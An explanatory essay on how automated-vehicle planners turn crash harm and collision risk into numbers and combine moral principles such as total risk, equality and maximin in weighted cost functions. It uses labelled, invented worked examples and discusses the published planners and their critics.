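# Writing moral principles as numbers in vehicle planners and testing them in simulated traffic

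## How a vehicle planner chooses, and where a moral principle can enter

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. Perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The planner chooses where the vehicle will move over the next few seconds, and a controller turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking. Since the mid-2010s, engineers and philosophers have asked whether the planner could also apply moral principles, such as keeping everyone's total risk low or protecting the person who stands to fare worst. Most of their proposals build on the fact that a planner already compares possible movements by giving each one a number. A moral principle can become part of that number, or a condition that rules out some movements before the comparison.

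### The planning cycle

A planner compares trajectories, each of which is a path together with the speed at each point along it. Two trajectories can follow the same path and still differ because only one involves braking.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner from the Technical University of Munich that works in four steps. It first generates many candidate trajectories from the vehicle's present state and estimates the risk each poses to every road user. It then sorts the candidates into four levels of validity. Third, it calculates a cost for each candidate in the highest level that contains any. Finally, the vehicle follows the lowest-cost trajectory for one time step before the planner starts again and replaces it with a new one.

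Candidates usually come from a set of end points. *RACP* (2024), a planner for traffic in which other road users might do one of several things, samples end states that cover keeping speed, accelerating and yielding, and combines them with keeping the lane, changing lane or edging sideways. Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra (2026), in *Waypoints Matter*, allowed 4,000 candidates per planning request over 60 metres of road. When they spaced the target points evenly, an average of 400 to 711 candidates were valid, depending on the spacing, and even the spacing with the fewest failures left 331 requests with no valid candidate. They deliberately scattered the vehicle's starting positions and headings, so these results don't show how often a planner fails in ordinary driving. The supply of candidates matters for ethics because a moral principle in the cost function can only affect the choice among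 them. The planner cannot choose a gentle swerve that would spare everybody if no target point leads to it.

To score a candidate, the planner also needs a forecast of how other road users will move. Geisslinger and colleagues use a neural network to predict each road user's most likely path, with a normal distribution around it, and the planner uses this to calculate the probability of a collision at each planned position. The highway system in Dietrich and Weisswange's *Distributive Justice as an Ethical Principle for Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Beyond Hazard Scenarios* (2019) also predicts how each of its own manoeuvres would change other drivers' likely behaviour. For example, a car stuck behind a lorry is more likely to pull out if the automated vehicle moves over and opens a gap. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) adds an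 estimate of how unsure other road users are about what the automated vehicle will do. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set these levels of uncertainty by hand because models of this kind are still at an early stage.

FrenetiX, an open-source planner, first rejects candidates that are unsafe or physically impossible, then picks the one with the lowest "user-defined" cost, according to *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026). A moral principle can enter through this cost, because whoever configures the planner writes it.

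Some planners use a solver to adjust a trajectory until its cost stops falling, instead of sampling a large pool of trajectories. Tolksdorf and colleagues use this method. The Chinese company Baidu used it in part, in a system that compares the best trajectory for each lane and shapes path and speed by mathematical optimisation. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018) reports 3,380 hours and about 68,000 kilometres of automated driving with that system by May 2018. The difference between the two designs matters little for the moral question, because in both the planner ranks the options by a formula and chooses the top one.

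### Costs, weights and constraints

A cost function is a formula that gives each trajectory a number, and the planner takes the lowest. (A utility function is the same thing with the sign reversed, so that the highest wins.) Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, introduce the idea with a task that has no moral content, steering a car along a desired path without jerking the wheel:

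J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here J is the cost. The first sum runs over N moments in the near future, and e(i) is the distance between the car's path and the desired path at moment i. The second sum runs over the steps between those moments. δ is the steering angle, so each term is the size of one change in steering. The weights C₁ and C₂ set how much each sum counts in the total.

A made-up example shows what a weight does. Trajectory A stays close to the desired path, with squared errors that add up to 0.2, but needs steering changes totalling 10 degrees. Trajectory B cuts the corner a little, so its squared errors add up to 1.0, but its steering changes total only 4 degrees. With C₁ at 1 and C₂ at 0.1, the weighted total is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 for A and 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 for B, and the car follows A because its total is lower. If C₂ rises to 0.2, the totals become 2.2 for A and 1.8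 for B, so the car follows B even though the road and the two trajectories are the same. Gerdes and Thornton make the general point that a higher C₂ produces a controller that allows some deviation from the path in order to steer gently.

The weights in this example act as an exchange rate between quantities that have no common unit. The choice changes when C₂ passes about 0.13, because six degrees of extra steering then count for more than 0.8 of extra squared error. Somebody has to pick that rate, and also the shape of each term. Because the formula here squares the errors, one deviation of a metre counts as much as four of half a metre. Both decisions are harmless in path tracking but much less so once a term stands for the risk to a person.

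Weights are a limited way to express priority. An engineer could give hitting a pedestrian a million times the cost of turning the wheel sharply, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that such a large difference makes the problem numerically unstable and can lead to rapidly changing or extreme commands. They also think a trade-off misdescribes the aim, since the car should avoid the collision however sharply it has to steer. A hard constraint expresses this aim directly by excluding every option that breaks it, whatever the cost of the remaining options. A soft constraint may be broken, but doing so adds a high, finite cost. Legal and physical limits can take the same mathematical form, so a planner can treat a double yellow line exactly as it treats the car's turning circle.

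Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder, where an obstacle blocks the car's lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, and it and the obstacle block the road for everyone behind. If the boundaries are soft, the car can go round. Where overtaking is legal, the engineers set a low penalty for crossing the centre line and keep a strict constraint against hitting other vehicles, so the car passes on the left when no one is coming. Where the view ahead is poor, it can use the shoulder. The three behaviours differ because of how the engineers encoded the road markings. The more hard constraints a planner has, the more likely it is to meet a situation in which no trajectory satisfies them all, and then it needs a rule for which to give up.

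### Moral theories in the planner's terms

Consequentialism recurs in this work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it as the view that normative properties, such as whether an act is right or wrong, depend only on consequences. In its most familiar form, utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total benefit, with everyone's benefit counting equally.

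Deontology holds that people have duties that can bind them even when breaking one would lead to a better result. A deontologist first asks what kind of act something is and whether a duty forbids it, then considers its consequences.

The third idea comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who wrote about the basic institutions of a society. His difference principle allows unequal shares of goods such as income only where the inequality benefits the worst-off members most, and he ranked it below equal liberty and equality of opportunity. Engineers have borrowed only the concern for the worst-off, judging each option by how it treats the person who does worst under it. Dietrich and Weisswange acknowledge that Rawls did not develop the principle for a few vehicles that briefly share a stretch of road, but they think it is appropriate to apply it there.

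Gerdes and Thornton match consequentialism and deontology to two parts of control mathematics. Choosing the inputs that minimise a cost function corresponds to consequentialism, provided that the cost captures what matters morally, and obeying a constraint corresponds to deontology. They think neither is enough alone. A single cost function for all the damage a crash might do would need far more information than the vehicle has, and the result depends heavily on whose damage is counted. A cost function that gave great weight to the car's occupants might give little to pedestrians, because hitting a pedestrian generally injures the occupants less than hitting another car. Rules alone fail when they conflict. Gerdes and Thornton therefore suggest using constraints for avoiding collisions and costs for traffic law. They treat traffic law as a cost because human drivers already treat it as something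 to weigh, for example when they cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked van.

Matching utilitarian principles to costs and duties to constraints is a useful guide to where things go in the software, but a loose account of the ethics. A planner can minimise a cost function that includes only the passenger's risk, but no utilitarian would accept it. Traffic law looks like a set of duties, yet Gerdes and Thornton treat it as a cost. Whether a principle is a cost or a constraint determines how the planner handles it, but does little to explain why anyone should hold it. Dietrich and Weisswange similarly object that simplified ethical concepts are used this way without a proper discussion of the parameters and of why the concepts suit driving. They also point out that a rule which in effect gives the loss of human life an infinite cost cannot help when every option endangers a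 life, because all the options then look equally bad.

Rawls's concern does not fit neatly into either half. Dietrich and Weisswange's planner calculates a cost for each affected vehicle under each manoeuvre, then chooses the manoeuvre whose highest cost to any one vehicle is lowest. Each manoeuvre still gets a single number, but because that number is not a sum, a large gain to four road users cannot make up for a small loss to the one who is worst placed.

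### Risk in ordinary driving

Even in ordinary driving, a planner that lets the vehicle move puts some risk on somebody, whether or not its engineers wrote a moral term into it. Geisslinger and colleagues note that a vehicle that accepted no risk of collision would hardly move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

Lane position is the simplest case. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describe a Google patent in which an automated vehicle keeps further from a lorry on one side, although this brings it closer to a small car on the other. This may make the automated vehicle safer, but it moves some risk onto the people in the small car. Krügel and Uhl gave 1,807 people in Germany a version of this choice, letting them place a car anywhere between two other road users. The middle position made a collision least likely, but participants tended to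 place the car nearer to the vehicle with fewer people in it, accepting a somewhat higher chance of a crash to shift risk away from the vehicle with more people.

Following distance works similarly. A short gap may save the passenger a little time, but it makes the people in the car ahead more likely to be hit from behind if they brake. A long gap protects them but can hold up the traffic behind.

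The timing of a manoeuvre also affects how risk is distributed. Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated an automated vehicle turning left across traffic at a junction. When its cost function included only its own risk, it turned before another vehicle reached the junction. When the function included the risk to the other vehicles as seen from their position, either alone or averaged with its own, it stopped and let one pass first. Dietrich and Weisswange found a smaller difference using recorded motorway driving. When a car to the right was closing on a slow lorry, their self-interested planner favoured driving straight on, which was more comfortable, while the version that prioritised the worst-placed vehicle favoured moving left to let the car out.

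### One emergency and three trajectories

The following emergency and all its numbers are invented. An automated vehicle with one passenger is driving along a two-lane road. A cyclist swerves in front of it while a car with one driver approaches in the opposite lane. The vehicle has three candidate trajectories left: it can brake in its lane (BRAKE), steer into the oncoming lane (CROSS), or leave the road for the verge (VERGE).

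Each cell in the table gives a person's risk, which is the probability that the person is in a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do to them. Harm ranges from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst injury, and engineers estimate it from factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact.

| Trajectory | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAKE | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010 | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040 | 0 |
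| CROSS | 0.06 × 0.50 = 0.030 | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030 | 0.06 × 0.50 = 0.030 |
| VERGE | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.080 | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010 | 0 |

The cyclist has the same 5 per cent chance of being hit in every row, but the severity of the injury differs. A planner that counted only the likelihood of a collision would therefore rate every option the same for the cyclist. BRAKE is best for the passenger and worst for the cyclist. VERGE is best for the cyclist and worst for the passenger, whose risk is eight times as high as under BRAKE. CROSS lowers the cyclist's risk a little by endangering a driver who would otherwise face no risk.

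*Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an interview from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), mentions almost the same dilemma, a cyclist in front against people in oncoming traffic. The interviewee calls the idea of a car deciding whose life is more valuable "deeply flawed", and adds that manufacturers have generally rejected the utilitarian solution and say they program their vehicles to be safe. In the table, however, no one's death is certain and no life is assigned a value. Three people face small, unequal risks, and each trajectory is safer for somebody and more dangerous for somebody else, so the aim of being safe does not yet determine which one the planner should choose.

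## Harm and risk as numbers

To weigh one person's risk against another's, a planner needs the two numbers behind each cell of the table: the probability of a collision and the resulting harm, for every road user on every candidate trajectory. The probability comes from the forecast. Harm is harder to estimate because somebody must first decide what counts as harm.

### From a crash to a number between 0 and 1

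Geisslinger and colleagues count only injury to people, not damage to property, and estimate it in two steps. They first work out how abruptly a crash would change a road user's velocity. Crash researchers write this change as Δv ("delta-v"). For road user A in a collision with road user B:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other. The fraction in front divides that speed according to mass, so the lighter party undergoes the larger change. The formula follows from conservation of momentum if the two parties move on together after the impact.

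The second step turns Δv into harm, H:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S and stays between 0 and 1. The coefficient c₁ sets how steeply harm rises with Δv, c₀ shifts the curve sideways, and c_area adjusts it for the part of the vehicle that is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the curve to the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government crash database. They made one version for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

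They fitted the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) grades single injuries from 0 to 6, where 3 is serious and 6 is the worst. A person's MAIS is their highest AIS grade on any part of the body, so MAIS3+ means at least one injury of grade 3 or above.

In the CROSS option from the running example, suppose that the automated vehicle and the oncoming car each weigh 1,500 kilograms and meet head-on, both travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h). Their relative speed is 24 metres per second, and because their masses are equal, each has a Δv of 12. The article gives the coefficients only as symbols, so this example uses made-up values for a frontal impact, with c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.35 and c_area = 0.8. The exponent is then 5 − 4.2 − 0.8 = 0, and H is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 for both the passenger and the oncoming driver, as in the table. If the oncoming vehicle were a 3,000-kilogram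 van, with the speeds and manoeuvre unchanged, the passenger's Δv would rise to 16 and their harm to 0.80, while the van driver's Δv would fall to 8 and their harm to 0.20.

Geisslinger (2024) explains in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* that the crash records were biased. They made a blow to the driver's side look more harmful than the same blow to the other side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. He removed this bias by treating the two sides as symmetrical. The harm curve also never reaches zero. With the made-up coefficients, even a Δv of zero gives a harm of about 0.015. Geisslinger considers this unimportant, since he expects a Δv of zero only when both parties are standing still. But a lorry that hits a pedestrian also has a Δv close to zero, because of its mass, so the formula slightly overstates the lorry driver's chance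 of serious injury.

### Thresholds instead of a curve

A planner can also use a limit above which a crash counts as severe. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) took such limits from earlier crash research. For vehicle occupants, a crash typically counts as severe once the probability of a MAIS3+ injury reaches 10 per cent.

| Type of collision | Δv limit (m/s) | In km/h |
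|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 6.94 | 25 |
| Vehicle, frontal | 7.78 | 28 |
| Vehicle, rear | 10.56 | 38 |
| Vehicle, driver's side | 5.56 | 20 |
| Vehicle, passenger's side | 6.39 | 23 |

The pedestrian limit is based on a different measure, the Injury Severity Score, which adds the squares of the AIS grades for the three worst-injured body regions. A case counts as severe if its score is above 9. A grade 3 injury alone scores exactly 9, so it counts as MAIS3+ but not as severe by this measure.

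A limit is easy to state and check, and nobody has to say how much worse one severe crash is than another. But near the limit, a difference of a tenth of a metre per second can change who gets hurt. In a hypothetical dilemma from Evans and colleagues, the vehicle must hit an oncoming car, a pedestrian or a wall. One of their decision rules protects the people outside the vehicle as long as the risk to its passengers is not severe. At 15 metres per second, every option is above the limit, so the rule protects the passengers and the vehicle hits the pedestrian. At 7.5 metres per second, the impact with the wall has a Δv of 6.07, below the frontal limit, so the vehicle hits the wall. On a logistic curve, a difference of a tenth of a metre per second changes the harm only slightly, though that can still be enough to change a close decision.

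Evans and colleagues also calculate a continuous harm value by multiplying Δv by a vulnerability factor, 1 / (1 − P), where P is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. In the faster version of their example, the pedestrian has a Δv of 14.1 and a harm of 15.71, while the passengers who hit the wall have a Δv of 14.2 and a harm of 15.80. The factor is therefore about 1.11 in both cases, which corresponds to a probability of 10 per cent. This means that the same change in velocity gives almost the same harm value for a pedestrian as for people inside a car. Evans and colleagues admit that the factor is an imperfect way to represent vulnerability. Geisslinger and colleagues use separate curves, which represent the difference in vulnerability better.

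Both approaches rely on old crash data, which has weaknesses. Evans and colleagues mention under-reporting, doubtful estimates of impact speed and the small number of countries that supply records. Their figures for vehicle occupants come from belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55 in crashes without a rollover. A vehicle's shape also matters, because the height of the bonnet's front edge affects which part of a pedestrian's body it strikes.

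### One number for a whole trajectory

The Munich planner looks two seconds ahead, and the risk to each person changes from moment to moment along a trajectory. To compare trajectories, it needs a single figure per person. Geisslinger and colleagues take the highest value over time:

R(u) = maximum over t of p(u, t) × H(u, t)

Here u is the trajectory, t is the moment and p is the probability of a collision at that moment. The formula doesn't add up the risks at different moments because they overlap. A 1 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist after 1.0 seconds and a 1 per cent chance after 1.1 seconds are largely the same possible collision, and a sum would count it twice.

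The maximum leaves out how long a danger lasts. Suppose one trajectory brings the probability of a collision to 0.010 for a single moment, while another holds it at 0.009 for ten moments, with the same harm throughout. The planner chooses the second. If a collision depends on one unknown, such as whether the cyclist will swerve, that choice is right, because the overall probability stays near 0.009. But if the ten moments are independent, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.991¹⁰, or about 0.086, more than eight times as high as on the rejected trajectory. Geisslinger acknowledges that the maximum neglects independent risks from the same road user, but thinks the approximation is unavoidable when the probabilities come from a neural network.

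It also leaves out when the danger comes. The planner makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, so it may replace a trajectory long before a danger two seconds away arrives. Geisslinger thought it reasonable to give later risks less weight, but decided against it because it would add another parameter and complicate the evaluation. Tolksdorf and colleagues discount later risks, and they add up the risks at each moment instead of taking the highest. Without the discount, their method would give the brief danger 0.010 and the lasting one 0.090, which reverses the choice. Adding up the risks discourages the vehicle from staying near a person, but it can count one possible collision many times.

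### What the number measures

Geisslinger sets harm (H) equal to the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, on the stated assumption that this probability correlates with the severity of the crash. This is plausible for ranking crashes, since a harder impact makes serious injury more likely and also tends to make the injury worse. But multiplying H by a probability requires more than a ranking, because the planner then treats a harm of 0.80 as exactly twice as bad as a harm of 0.40.

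The harm number barely changes near the top of the curve. With the made-up coefficients, a rise in Δv from 8 to 16 metres per second lifts harm from 0.20 to 0.80, but a rise from 22 to 30 lifts it only from 0.97 to just under 1.00, because serious injury was already close to certain. A planner that uses this number would assign almost no benefit to braking that cuts Δv from 30 to 22, even though the chance of death can be a good deal lower at 22.

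Taken literally, though, the product has a clear meaning. H is the probability of serious injury if a collision happens, so multiplying it by the probability of a collision gives the person's probability of being seriously injured in a collision. Under CROSS, the oncoming driver's risk is 0.06 × 0.50 and the cyclist's is 0.05 × 0.60. The driver is more likely to be in a collision but less likely to be seriously injured if one happens. Both have a 3 per cent chance of serious injury, so it makes sense to call their risks equal.

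On this reading, a crash that can cause nothing worse than a bruise has a true harm of zero, however likely it is. The common objection that such products treat a likely bruise and an unlikely death as equal therefore does not apply in that form. Instead, the scale fails to distinguish between serious injuries, since a 3 per cent chance of a broken thigh and a 3 per cent chance of death both score 0.03.

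However, Geisslinger and colleagues also describe H as a scale from no harm to the greatest possible harm, and the original objection applies in full to that description. A 30 per cent chance of a harm of 0.10 and a 3 per cent chance of a harm of 1.00 both give a risk of 0.03. Geisslinger accepts that very different combinations of probability and harm can give the same risk value, and his cost function includes a separate term that depends on harm but not on probability.

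Geisslinger and colleagues expressly decline to decide whether death or a lifelong limiting injury is worse. But their planner still has to use a number for each, and a crash that is certain to cause either one gets a harm of 1. The planner therefore treats the two as equally bad, which is as much a moral judgement as ranking one above the other.

The cyclist's 0.60 and the driver's 0.50 are easy to compare as probabilities, because they refer to the same class of injury. Weighing them against each other morally requires the further assumption that an injury in this class matters equally whoever suffers it. AIS grades mainly reflect the threat to life, so an injury that ends a pianist's career can fall below grade 3. Leaving out such differences may be wise, since a planner that used details of people's lives would soon be ranking them by age or sex. Ignoring the number of people in a car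 is harder to defend. Geisslinger points out that the vehicle doesn't know how many people are in another car or where they sit, so a full car gets one harm value, just like a car with only a driver.

### Hansson's objections to expected values

Geisslinger and colleagues define risk as an expected value, a probability multiplied by a measure of the consequences. They cite *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson for this definition, though Hansson is a prominent critic of treating expected values as a sufficient guide to which risks are acceptable.

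Hansson objects that multiplying an outcome's probability by its severity is only one way to combine them, and that a reasonable person may want to give a small chance of disaster more weight than the product does. He also objects that expected values leave out the relations between people: who imposes the risk, who benefits from it, and whether the person exposed to it has agreed. Under CROSS, the cyclist and the oncoming driver have equal risks, but the cyclist was already in danger, while the driver faced none until the automated vehicle steered into the opposite lane. Many people would think this difference matters, but the product does not reflect it.

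Hansson's other main worry is that we seldom know probabilities outside games of chance. Writing one down can make a situation nobody understands look like a game with known odds.

The engineers reply that a planner needs some estimate of harm, and needs it in time. Geisslinger kept his harm model simple because the planner has to evaluate a huge number of possible collisions in every cycle. He and his colleagues accept that perfect solutions will probably never exist, but don't think this should stop engineers from starting. Their reply is a good answer to the worry about unknown probabilities, because a planner that doesn't estimate harm still has to choose, and in effect it treats every collision as equally harmful, which is a worse guess.

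The need for fast computation is a weaker answer to Hansson's other objections. A planner could keep probability and harm as two separate numbers, or mark the trajectories that endanger someone who would otherwise be safe, with very little extra computing time. Engineers who merge everything into one product are making a judgement about what matters that time limits don't require.

### Uncertain inputs

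The probabilities can be no more accurate than the information used to calculate them. Geisslinger and colleagues model only the uncertainty in the forecast, not errors in detecting and locating other road users or in following the planned trajectory. Sensors also have a limited range, and a cyclist they haven't detected adds nothing to the calculated risk of any trajectory. Geisslinger also notes that another driver who brakes for something outside the automated vehicle's view may appear to be behaving irresponsibly.

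More recent work has not settled on one way to calculate the probability. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) train a driving agent by trial and error in simulation, and take the harm formula and the maximum over time from Geisslinger and colleagues. They assume reliable perception. For pedestrians and cyclists, they use recorded paths with random noise added, so the agent never has to forecast these movements from scratch. They set the collision probability to zero unless the outlines of the vehicle and the other road user would overlap if both followed their expected paths. If the outlines would overlap, their formula amounts to e^(−D²/2), where D is the distance between the two positions, measured in units of the forecast's spread.

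Oddly, this method can give a higher collision probability when the forecast is vaguer. Suppose that the vehicle's planned position is 2 metres from the cyclist's expected position, close enough for their outlines to overlap. If the forecast has a spread of 1 metre in every direction, D is 2 and the probability is about 0.14. If the spread is 2 metres, D is 1 and the probability is about 0.61, over four times as high. The Munich planner instead adds up the share of the forecast that falls within the space the vehicle will occupy. If the cyclist's expected position is well inside that space, a vaguer forecast puts more of the distribution outside it and lowers the probability. Both methods produce a number called a collision probability and multiply it by the same harm formula, but a maximum acceptable risk chosen for one planner would not mean the same thing in the other.

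Harm is also uncertain, because nobody knows the exact speed and angle of a crash in advance. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore define risk as the expected severity of a collision, averaged over the other road user's possible positions, headings and speeds. They cover each vehicle's outline with a row of circles and give each pair of circles its own severity function, so a rear impact can count differently from a frontal one.

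Because the harm curve is not a straight line, the average harm of a crash can differ from the harm at its average Δv. With the made-up coefficients, a crash equally likely to have a Δv of 4 or 12 metres per second has an average harm of about 0.28. A planner that used the average Δv of 8 would get 0.20.

Evans and colleagues average over the vehicle's own errors instead. In their dilemma, each manoeuvre has an 80 per cent chance of going as planned and a 10 per cent chance of ending in each neighbouring outcome. Hitting the pedestrian would not harm the passengers, but a vehicle that chooses this manoeuvre might hit the oncoming car, with a harm to the passengers of 8.77, or the wall, with a harm of 15.80. Their expected harm is therefore 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80, or about 2.46.

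Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for ignoring differences in how badly a collision would hurt each road user and in how much road users know about each other's movements. The criticism about injury is hard to reconcile with the Δv formula, which gives a van driver and a car passenger different harms in the same crash. The criticism about knowledge is stronger. A cyclist in front of an automated vehicle doesn't know its plan, so they have to guess whether it will brake or swerve, and may move the wrong way. The Munich planner's figure for the cyclist's risk includes the uncertainty in predicting the cyclist's movements, but not the cyclist's uncertainty about the vehicle.

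## Principles as terms in a weighted sum

Once every person has a risk and a harm value on every trajectory, the planner still has to reduce those numbers to one cost per trajectory. Geisslinger and colleagues give each moral principle its own formula, multiply each result by a weight w, and add them up:

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M

The terms stand for the Bayes principle (keep the total risk low), the equality principle (keep differences in risk small) and the maximin principle (make the worst outcome for anyone as mild as possible). The full formula also subtracts a term for responsibility, which the simulations did not include.

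In ordinary driving, the planner adds costs for comfort and for progress towards the destination. If no valid trajectory remains, it drops both and minimises only the risk cost. Doubling all three weights makes the vehicle more cautious in ordinary driving but has no effect in such an emergency, where only the ratios between the weights matter. The running example treats the choice between BRAKE, CROSS and VERGE as an emergency of this kind.

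### The three formulas

The Bayes term is the average risk across the n people involved:

J_B(u) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n

Everyone's risk counts the same, so a decrease in one person's risk offsets an equal increase in another's. CROSS and VERGE both have an average risk of 0.030, although CROSS gives three people 0.030 each and VERGE puts 0.080 on the passenger alone.

The equality term is the average difference in risk between two people:

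J_E(u) = (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The three people form three pairs. Under BRAKE, the differences in risk are 0.030 between passenger and cyclist, 0.010 between passenger and oncoming driver, and 0.040 between cyclist and driver, so the average is 0.0267. Geisslinger and colleagues include this term because minimising the total alone could leave one person with an exceptionally high risk. But the term doesn't depend on how high the risks are, so it is zero whether everyone faces a risk of 0.03 or 0.30.

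The maximin term uses harm instead of risk:

J_M(u) = (max H_i(u))^γ

Here max H_i is the greatest harm that any person could suffer on the trajectory, and γ (gamma) is an exponent of at least 1. Geisslinger and colleagues trace this term to Rawls. It includes only the harm to the person who could suffer most, and it leaves out the probability of that harm.

| Trajectory | Average risk | Average difference in risk | Greatest harm |
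|---|---|---|---|
| BRAKE | 0.0167 | 0.0267 | 0.80 |
| CROSS | 0.0300 | 0 | 0.60 |
| VERGE | 0.0300 | 0.0533 | 0.40 |

When each principle is used alone, Bayes picks BRAKE, equality picks CROSS and maximin picks VERGE. They disagree because of the invented numbers. In real traffic, one trajectory may well be best under all three principles, since slowing down often lowers everyone's risk and makes any crash less severe.

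### Equal weights and the exponent

If the engineers don't want to favour any principle, the obvious choice is to give each a weight of 1. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations as an example, not a recommendation. The table shows what happens in the running example under three settings.

| Setting | BRAKE | CROSS | VERGE | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights 1, γ = 1 | 0.843 | 0.630 | 0.483 | VERGE |
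| All weights 1, γ = 10 | 0.151 | 0.036 | 0.083 | CROSS |
| Bayes weight 10, others 1, γ = 10 | 0.301 | 0.306 | 0.353 | BRAKE |

With γ at 1, the maximin term almost entirely determines the choice of trajectory. A term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much it varies between the candidates, so equal weights give equal influence only if the terms vary by similar amounts. Between the best and worst trajectories, the maximin term varies by 0.40, the equality term by 0.053 and the Bayes term by 0.013. The maximin principle therefore has about thirty times the influence of the Bayes principle, even though their weights are equal. The maximin term varies more because it uses harm, whereas the Bayes term uses risk, which includes the usually small probability of a collision.

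Geisslinger and colleagues introduce γ for this reason, calling it a discount factor that makes up for the missing probabilities. Harm lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. In the example, the choice switches from VERGE to CROSS once γ passes about 5.5. BRAKE can't win at any value of γ while the weights are equal, because CROSS has a lower maximum harm and its advantage on equality exceeds its disadvantage on average risk. With γ at 10, BRAKE wins only once the Bayes weight exceeds about 9.6.

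An exponent shrinks a term, but it also changes the ratio between harms. With a small weight instead, BRAKE's greatest harm would still count twice as much as VERGE's, whereas with γ at 10 it counts 1,024 times as much. Lowering the greatest harm from 1.0 to 0.9 then reduces the term by 0.65, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces it by less than 0.001. A high γ thus narrows the concern for the worst-off to near-certain serious injury. This partly makes up for the flat top of the harm curve. In the earlier example of braking that cuts Δv from 30 to 22 metres per second, harm hardly changes, but its tenth power falls by about 0.24.

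The effect can be too strong at the lower end. With the coefficients Li and Okhrin publish for the harm curve, a side impact with a Δv of 12 metres per second has a harm of about 0.11, and the tenth power of that is less than one billionth. In a planner with these coefficients and a γ of 10, the maximin term would almost never affect a choice between crashes at moderate speeds.

The value of γ therefore matters as much as the weights, but neither article gives it. Geisslinger and colleagues require only that γ is at least 1. The description page of the planner's public code repository, *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* (under the Munich institute's account, TUMFTM), names three weight settings, "ethical", "ego" and "standard", but lists no numbers for them. Li and Okhrin give each of the three principles a weight of 3.33, for a total of about 10, the weight they give the vehicle's own risk in a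 selfish version. Their formula contains γ, but their table of parameter values omits it. The γ of 10 in the running example is only an illustration, and without the real value a reader can't work out from the equal weights which principle dominated in either set of simulations.

*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (Wei and Wang, 2023) changes the balance by adding a term to the Munich cost. The term is meant to apply only when the total risk exceeds a reference value. But the paper defines that value as the total risk divided by the number of risks to the automated vehicle, so any total above zero exceeds it whenever there are two or more such risks. As printed, the term then adds the total risk again, much like a higher Bayes weight.

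Across 2,000 simulated scenarios, total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, while harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. A stronger Bayes principle might produce this pattern, since it permits a worse result for one group if the total improves. Wei and Wang suspect the new term's weight is the cause, but they also changed the model that forecasts other road users' movements, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

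### Putting the terms on one scale

A common remedy for unequal scales is normalisation, which means rescaling each term before applying the weights. One simple method gives the best available trajectory 0 on each term and the worst 1, with the others in proportion. With γ at 1, the running example becomes:

| Trajectory | Bayes | Equality | Maximin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAKE | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
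| CROSS | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| VERGE | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |

Each principle now has the same range, BRAKE and CROSS tie, and VERGE comes last. But the result depends on which other candidates are in the pool. Suppose the planner also generates HOLD, in which the vehicle keeps its speed and has a 70 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.90 to the cyclist and 0.20 to the passenger. HOLD is not the best option under any of the principles. Yet adding it stretches the scales for average risk and for differences in risk so much that the other three trajectories score nearly the same on both, while the scale for harm changes much less. The new totals are 0.86 for BRAKE, 0.46 for CROSS and 0.18 for VERGE, which moves VERGE from last place to first. A planner that samples hundreds of candidates will generate many that, like HOLD, nobody would choose but that can still change the ranking.

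Engineers can avoid this by dividing each term by its typical size over a large set of scenarios, which keeps the scale the same from one planning cycle to the next. The scale still depends on which scenarios they choose. The 2,000 used by Geisslinger and colleagues mix recorded traffic with situations designed to be dangerous, and a scale based on quiet motorways would be different. Whatever the scenarios, how much a term typically varies is a fact about roads and vehicles, and it gives no reason to think that the three principles deserve equal influence.

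Stating the trade-off that a set of weights implies is probably more useful than giving the weights alone, because a reader who sees only three weights of 1 can't tell what there is to object to. With equal weights and γ at 1, the planner will accept an increase of 0.01 in average risk to lower the greatest harm by slightly more than 0.01. For three people, that increase means 0.03 more expected serious injuries. Most people would reject this exchange if it were described to them, because the greatest harm may belong to a crash that almost certainly won't happen.

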